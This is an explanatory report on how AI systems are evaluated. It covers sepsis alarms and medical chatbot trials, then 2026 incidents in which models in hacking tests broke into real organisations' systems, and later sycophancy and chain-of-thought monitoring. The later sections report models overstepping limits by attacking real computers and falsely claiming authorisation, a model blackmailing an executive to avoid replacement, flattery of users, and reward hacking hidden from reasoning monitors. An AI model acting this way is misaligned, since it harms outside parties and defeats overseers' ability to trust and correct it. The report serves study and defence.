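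Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a study co-author who said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from two US government health agencies. Epic's AUC described how well the model predicted billing codes for sepsis, so Epic had in effect checked one proxy against another.

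Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alarm caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

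### Predictions that followed the doctors

A correct prediction is of little use once doctors have begun treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital and calculated the model's accuracy three times, changing only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
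|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very sick patients. Before any of these orders appeared, the model did no better than guessing.

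Suppose a doctor begins to suspect sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. The orders go into the patient's record. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so its score rises at 12:15. The patient meets the formal criteria at 1:00. In a standard validation, this counts as a warning 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor had already acted. This sequence was common at Michigan, where 85 per cent of sepsis cases showed some sign of treatment before they met the criteria. Researchers call the problem label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it.

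Leakage probably accounts for only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the lack of early data lowered the AUC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much its accuracy depended on the doctors' suspicions.

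### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it also learns from an international clinical definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the developer's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. Leaving out predictions made after doctors had acted lowered the range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. The model's correct predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system.

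False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60 per cent of cases, 74 to 87 per cent of alerts were false. The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, because the model cannot score them reliably before a blood count is available. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so the model would have caught about 42 per cent of the total. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

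The 2026 study did not examine whether the alarm saved lives. There is some evidence for a rival alarm, TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 hospital visits, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. However, the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Those who responded late may have been busier or had patients whose sepsis was harder to recognise, and either could explain some of the difference.

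### Chatbots in the hands of the public

A medical chatbot depends on what its user types, whereas a sepsis alarm gets its data from the hospital's records. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied the effects of this dependence in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public short descriptions of medical situations, drawn from ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

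The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, one language model each. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

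People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* notes that they were worse at identifying relevant conditions. The 94.9 per cent also overstates the models' knowledge, since the models alone chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of its conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Some advice was also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care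 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients because they are cheaper than people. Bean's team also tried this, with a language model playing the participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their results poorly predicted how people would do. The simulation left out much of the difficulty that the study was meant to measure. A language model playing a patient has the full description in its input and tends to report the symptoms clearly, while real users may not know that the sudden onset of a headache matters, or which of three suggested conditions to take seriously.

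The study's participants were acting out an illness, and somebody in real pain might describe it better or worse. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages should not be applied to current chatbots without a new trial with people. A higher score on medical questions would not replace such a trial, because the models in this study already named a relevant condition in almost every case when they worked alone.

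Physicians can have the same problem. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid these problems with a tool that doesn't rely on anyone to ask the right question. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer fills in the patient's record. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice the officer can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can still overrule it.

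Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report what happened when Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in its 15 Nairobi clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates for the main study period:

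| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

This is much better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because the clinicians were treating real patients. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it, but the random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have influenced the result.

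However, the physicians judged only what clinicians had written down. The tool encouraged fuller notes, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better records of similar care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scores were 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason for the difference, since the clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to check.

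Much of the benefit depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians, tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share of these visits fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

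Turning the alert count into a target could have encouraged people to reduce alerts without improving care. Penda had an unusually good way to check this, by comparing the alerts with physicians' ratings. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis, and in 21 per cent of those that ended in green. Alert colour did not predict errors in the choice of tests, which physicians found in 29 per cent of visits that ended in red and 31 per cent of those that ended in green.

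### Did the patients do better?

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39 per cent answered. Of these, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9 per cent, against 12.3 per cent of those given only appropriate ones), presumably because they had received the drugs they wanted.

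In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes directly in a later trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed.

The tool again improved the written record. Reviewers who assessed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent).

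Those raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, but the trial's main analysis leans towards using it. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. Zimmerman contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Its results make a large effect on treatment failure unlikely but a small one possible.

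A large effect would have been hard to achieve because about 98 per cent of patients had no treatment failure, whether or not their clinician used AI. Even perfect advice could have prevented only about two failures per hundred patients. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, with 33 in the whole trial. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more where care is worse.

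### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. The company also published the results in *Science*. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and decide which tests are worth their cost.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, describes the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. This is harder than an exam question that supplies all the relevant facts, and closer to what a doctor does.

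Park (2026), in a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the main results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 22% unaided, 36% with textbooks and internet search |
| Cases from US emergency departments | 80% | 47% |

The results are strong evidence that the system is better than generalist doctors at diagnosis in these exercises. The emergency cases are especially useful, because they are closer to ordinary hospital work than cases a journal selected for their difficulty. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test.

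EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the exercises provide no direct evidence about patient outcomes. The gatekeeper has a complete file and answers every request, whereas a patient may forget a symptom and a laboratory may lose a sample. Every journal case also has a serious diagnosis, so we can learn little from a high score about how often the system would send someone with an ordinary headache for needless scans. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to answer these questions.

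### From model accuracy to patient benefit

To improve a patient's health, a model must be accurate for similar patients and produce its output early enough to give clinicians information they don't already have. Its users must supply the relevant facts and understand the answer. Clinicians must then change what they do, and that change must benefit the patient. The studies cover different parts of this sequence.

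| Step | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on prepared cases | Microsoft; the models alone in the Oxford trial | Strong for diagnosis, weaker for choosing what to do |
| Accurate in the hospital, before doctors act | Kamran and colleagues; the 2026 study of Epic's model | Old version failed; new version did well, with many false alarms |
| People reach better decisions with it | The Oxford trial; Goh and colleagues | No significant improvement |
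| Clinicians make fewer errors with real patients | Korom and colleagues | Fewer errors, judged from written notes |
| Patients do better | Agweyu and colleagues | No significant difference within 14 days |

Clinicians may not follow a tool's advice even when it is good, as the Kenyan trial showed. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28 per cent. A more accurate model could improve at most the 8 per cent of alerts that the experts did not judge safe and appropriate, so Penda would probably gain more from finding out why clinicians don't follow good advice.

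Few hospitals could run a trial with 100,000 patients, and none could repeat it every time a developer updates a model. They will have to rely on intermediate measures such as error rates. These are surrogate endpoints, much like the heart rhythms in CAST, and they also need to be checked against patients' health. The earlier steps are much cheaper to test locally. During its first study, Penda ran AI Consult for the clinicians who did not have it, recording the alerts without showing them. A hospital can do the same with a sepsis alarm before releasing it to its wards in stages, and count how many alerts would have reached a doctor who had not already ordered antibiotics.

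## Security tests that reached real computers

Before releasing a model, developers test its hacking abilities to learn what it could do if misused. These tests are hard to make harmless because the model has to attack something. Developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack and rely on the test environment to keep the model away from real computers. In 2026, several of these environments failed to do so.

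### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find secret information on a fictional target's computers. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

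| Model | What it entered or attacked | How it explained this in its reasoning | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public repository, then entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | One unrelated company's systems | The internet was a sealed replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |
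| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | The company's server stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An unrelated organisation's machine | The machine belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found three incidents of its own only because this disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 of its test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

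The search had missed some runs. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. That incident happened in January, so at least one route to the internet had been open for about six months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its judgement of the models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. The evidence that they believed this was mostly their own written reasoning. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on,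 and for recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Other developers had similar incidents. CTV News reported in August that a Meta model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service during a test. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without taking data (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The security firm Irregular had run the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

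### Checking that a test is sealed

The testers confused simulation, in which the companies, employees and secrets are invented, with isolation, in which the model has no connection to the outside world. The two usually go together. Irregular had invented the target companies, and Anthropic's prompts described the environment as offline, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic had made sure that it was. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

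Testers can directly check whether the environment is isolated from the internet by trying, before the run, to reach their own outside server from inside it. The attempt should fail. They have to repeat this from every machine the model is allowed to attack. The internal research model got out through its targets, which had internet access, so checking only its starting machine could have given a false pass. Recording outgoing traffic during the run would catch a connection that opens after the check.

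Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment. This addresses cases like OpenAI's, where the environment was closed but had a flaw nobody knew about. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which no isolation check would have helped because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions.

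Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model whose target is unreachable tends to look elsewhere. That check alone would not have prevented two of the four incidents. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 version broke its own target by accident. The Opus 4.6 version then tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

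Another recommendation is to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and misleads the model about its situation.

### Why the models carried on

Some confusion was reasonable, because the models had been given false information and security exercises are meant to look real. But evidence that this was not a simulation kept growing, and Mythos 5 kept finding ways to dismiss it. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

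Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only 1 per cent of them. The comparison overstates the model's bias towards believing it was in a simulation, because the prompt, which the copies had not seen, gave it a legitimate reason to expect one.

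That reason should have weakened during the run. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then makes several independent observations, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After two observations the odds are about even, and after three they are about ten to one in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by supposing that the simulation was "very elaborate". No observation could distinguish a perfect replica from the real internet, but hardly anyone would build such a replica for one exercise, so that explanation was unlikely from the start.

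Anthropic's replays suggest that a mistaken belief was only part of the problem. The researchers restarted from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before. It gave up the original plan only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

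If Mythos 5 had only mistaken a proxy for a property, it should have changed course on learning that the proxy was unreliable. It mostly did not, so the declaration may have been more an excuse for finishing the task than the reason for continuing. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when challenged, although even a 5 per cent chance of attacking a stranger's computers is a good reason to stop an exercise.

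The research model is a better example of an honest mistake, though it was biased too. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before reaching the wrong answer. What it did also depended on that answer. When the researchers replayed the end of the run, the model always backed off if they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did if they inserted one that the internet was simulated. With neither statement, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

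Opus 4.7 made a different error. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, but took the shared name and its ability to reach the company's website together as a sign that it had permission to attack. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, though it always conceded that nobody had authorised it when asked who had. Adding a business registration record to show that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading.

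### From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

Anthropic's audits of its models before release gave no warning of conduct this serious. None included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The company has since built simulated versions of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

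Those figures are hard to translate into a risk for users because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and ordinary users rarely give a model an impossible hacking task. Every model that did serious harm had also correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. The tests cannot show how often the newer models would do the same on real systems.

Models can often tell that they are in a test. A simulated customer may write like a language model, a reply may arrive faster than a real network could deliver it, or the task may resemble a published benchmark. Models also do much of their training in simulated settings, so they may tend to assume a simulation when they are unsure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness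 or risk in the real world. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it would be in use. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models a fictional office job and an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, by contrast, thinking that the situation was fake seemed to make harmful actions more likely. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse. They need to know what the model thinks the situation is and what it thinks is acceptable there.

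### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a more general argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They say that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while outside evaluators mostly see only its outputs. Those outputs can't provide this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that never had one.

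They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The claim that Irregular's environments were sealed was not fragile in the second sense, because a connection test would have been the right kind of evidence. No equally direct test exists for hidden objectives.

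The argument is correct about a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but to do that a real model would have to recognise every test and never slip. The 2026 incidents give some reason to doubt that current models could. The research model deliberated at length about whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. A model that can make that mistake can probably also make the opposite one during a test, and then reveal what it would otherwise hide. Clean test results are therefore some evidence against a hidden objective, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often a concealing model would slip. The argument will become stronger if models get better at recognising tests.

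The legal part of the argument is less convincing. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the original legal text. One of their main examples, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. It does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. The mismatch they describe arises when a regulator or developer treats the required tests as such proof.

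Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or robustness to specified changes in the input. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability or a harmful tendency, since one instance is enough. Nobody needs to examine the internals of Mythos 5 to know that it will sometimes attack real systems during an exercise. Good behaviour in an audit is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well in situations the auditors did not think of.

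### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to examine models' internal workings too. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

A probe's output is also a proxy. The researchers have to train and check it on responses they already know to be deceptive or honest, and deception in ordinary use may look different. Even if the accuracy carried over, most alarms could be false, as they were with the sepsis model. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and also flag 999 honest ones, so about one flag in eleven would be correct.

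Internal evidence can be hard to interpret. In its investigation, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 steps, and in 44 of these the tool's description included a sign that the environment was real. The model might have had doubts it did not write down, but the tool's descriptions can be false. Some of its other descriptions, such as "building a justification for continuing", might just describe the text the model was writing. Anthropic considers these results weak evidence and still puts more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions.

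Internal evidence is useful mainly because it can fail for different reasons than behavioural evidence. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might still show internal signs of recognising it. Seth and Sankarapu propose combining three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement among the three would be more convincing than any one result, much as Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety questionnaire gained support from a pattern of correlations.

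However, the trial they propose is limited to claims that an evaluator can settle on a set of test cases, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. Ordinary behavioural tests already provide useful evidence about those claims, and the trial would not test the claim that worries them most. A closer test is an auditing game they cite, in which investigators looked for an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. The difference in access makes it hard to say how much the tools contributed, but the game did have a reference outcome, because its organisers knew the hidden objective.

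## When the monitored signal improves and the behaviour does not

Anthropic's best evidence about why Mythos 5 attacked a real company was what the model wrote while it worked. Developers use signals such as a model's written reasoning and users' ratings of its answers to learn how it behaves. These signals can become misleading once training rewards the model for improving them. This happened with users' ratings of ChatGPT in 2025, and Google has since described a case involving written reasoning.

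### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

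A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update was trained and why it passed review. During training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of the user, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

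Some invented scores show how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a user proposes a bad plan. A candid reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 0.2 of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A change that raises this weight to 0.3 leaves the candid reply ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69. Two such changes together raise the weight to 0.4, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would not have seen the order reverse.

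### Why OpenAI launched it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline tests that score the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The update generally did well on these, including the tests of behaviour. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and the users with the update seemed to like it.

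Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could do, but a flattering model can also harm users who have no malicious intent.

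OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers had a vague objection. It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had reacted well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If flattery gets a thumbs-up in training, it will probably get one in a trial, so OpenAI could have expected a good result whether the update had made the model more helpful or only more agreeable. The ratings also came soon after each answer, and someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan may feel differently after losing money on it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a forum post that reproduces part of OpenAI's first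 explanation, includes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI knew it was relying on proxies, and it describes its offline tests as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. Knowing this helped little without a measure of what the tests left out, and the only one available was the testers' impressions. In hindsight the testers seem to have been right, but how much weight their impressions deserved at the time depends on how often testers say the same about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI does not report.

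User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI changed, and later evidence

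OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or an imperfect measure, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, improve its offline tests and trials, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

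A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April update, but the commitment to act on testers' judgement matters more because testers may notice faults that nobody has thought to test for. That commitment will also delay some updates that turn out to have been fine.

Later evidence suggests that models can still defer too readily to their users. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark whose grading programs sometimes accepted defective results. When the researchers added plausible but wrong advice from the user about how to do each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

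This is a different fault from flattery, in a different company's model, so it is not evidence of how well OpenAI's changes worked. But it resembles flattery in that a model that follows a user's bad method gives them what they asked for at the expense of what they wanted, which was to get the task done. Terminal-Bench's tests could detect this failure because, unlike a thumbs-up, they do not depend on whether the user was pleased.

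### The penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for cheating. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a model sometimes quit a set of tests early to make it look as though they had passed. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95 per cent.

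A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record even when nobody penalises what it writes. Naru News describes an experiment in which Anthropic put hints about the answer into its questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four. Cheating on a long task is probably easier to spot, because the model usually has to plan it.

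*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

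Words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often at the end of training than at the start. Google also measured the share of shortcuts the model took silently, without mentioning them in its reasoning. That share rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. Because these are percentages of shortcuts rather than of all the model's answers, they do not show how often the model cheated.

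The number of shortcuts could have gone down or up. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 were open and 11 were silent. The table applies the final share of 36.4 per cent to three different totals.

| Change in the total | Open shortcuts at the end | Silent shortcuts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by about 45% | 35 | 20 |
| Stayed the same | 64 | 36 |
| Rose by 26% | 80 | 46 |

In the first row, open shortcuts are assumed to fall by 61 per cent, as the vocabulary did, and the number of silent shortcuts still nearly doubles. It would have stayed the same only if the total had fallen by 69 per cent.

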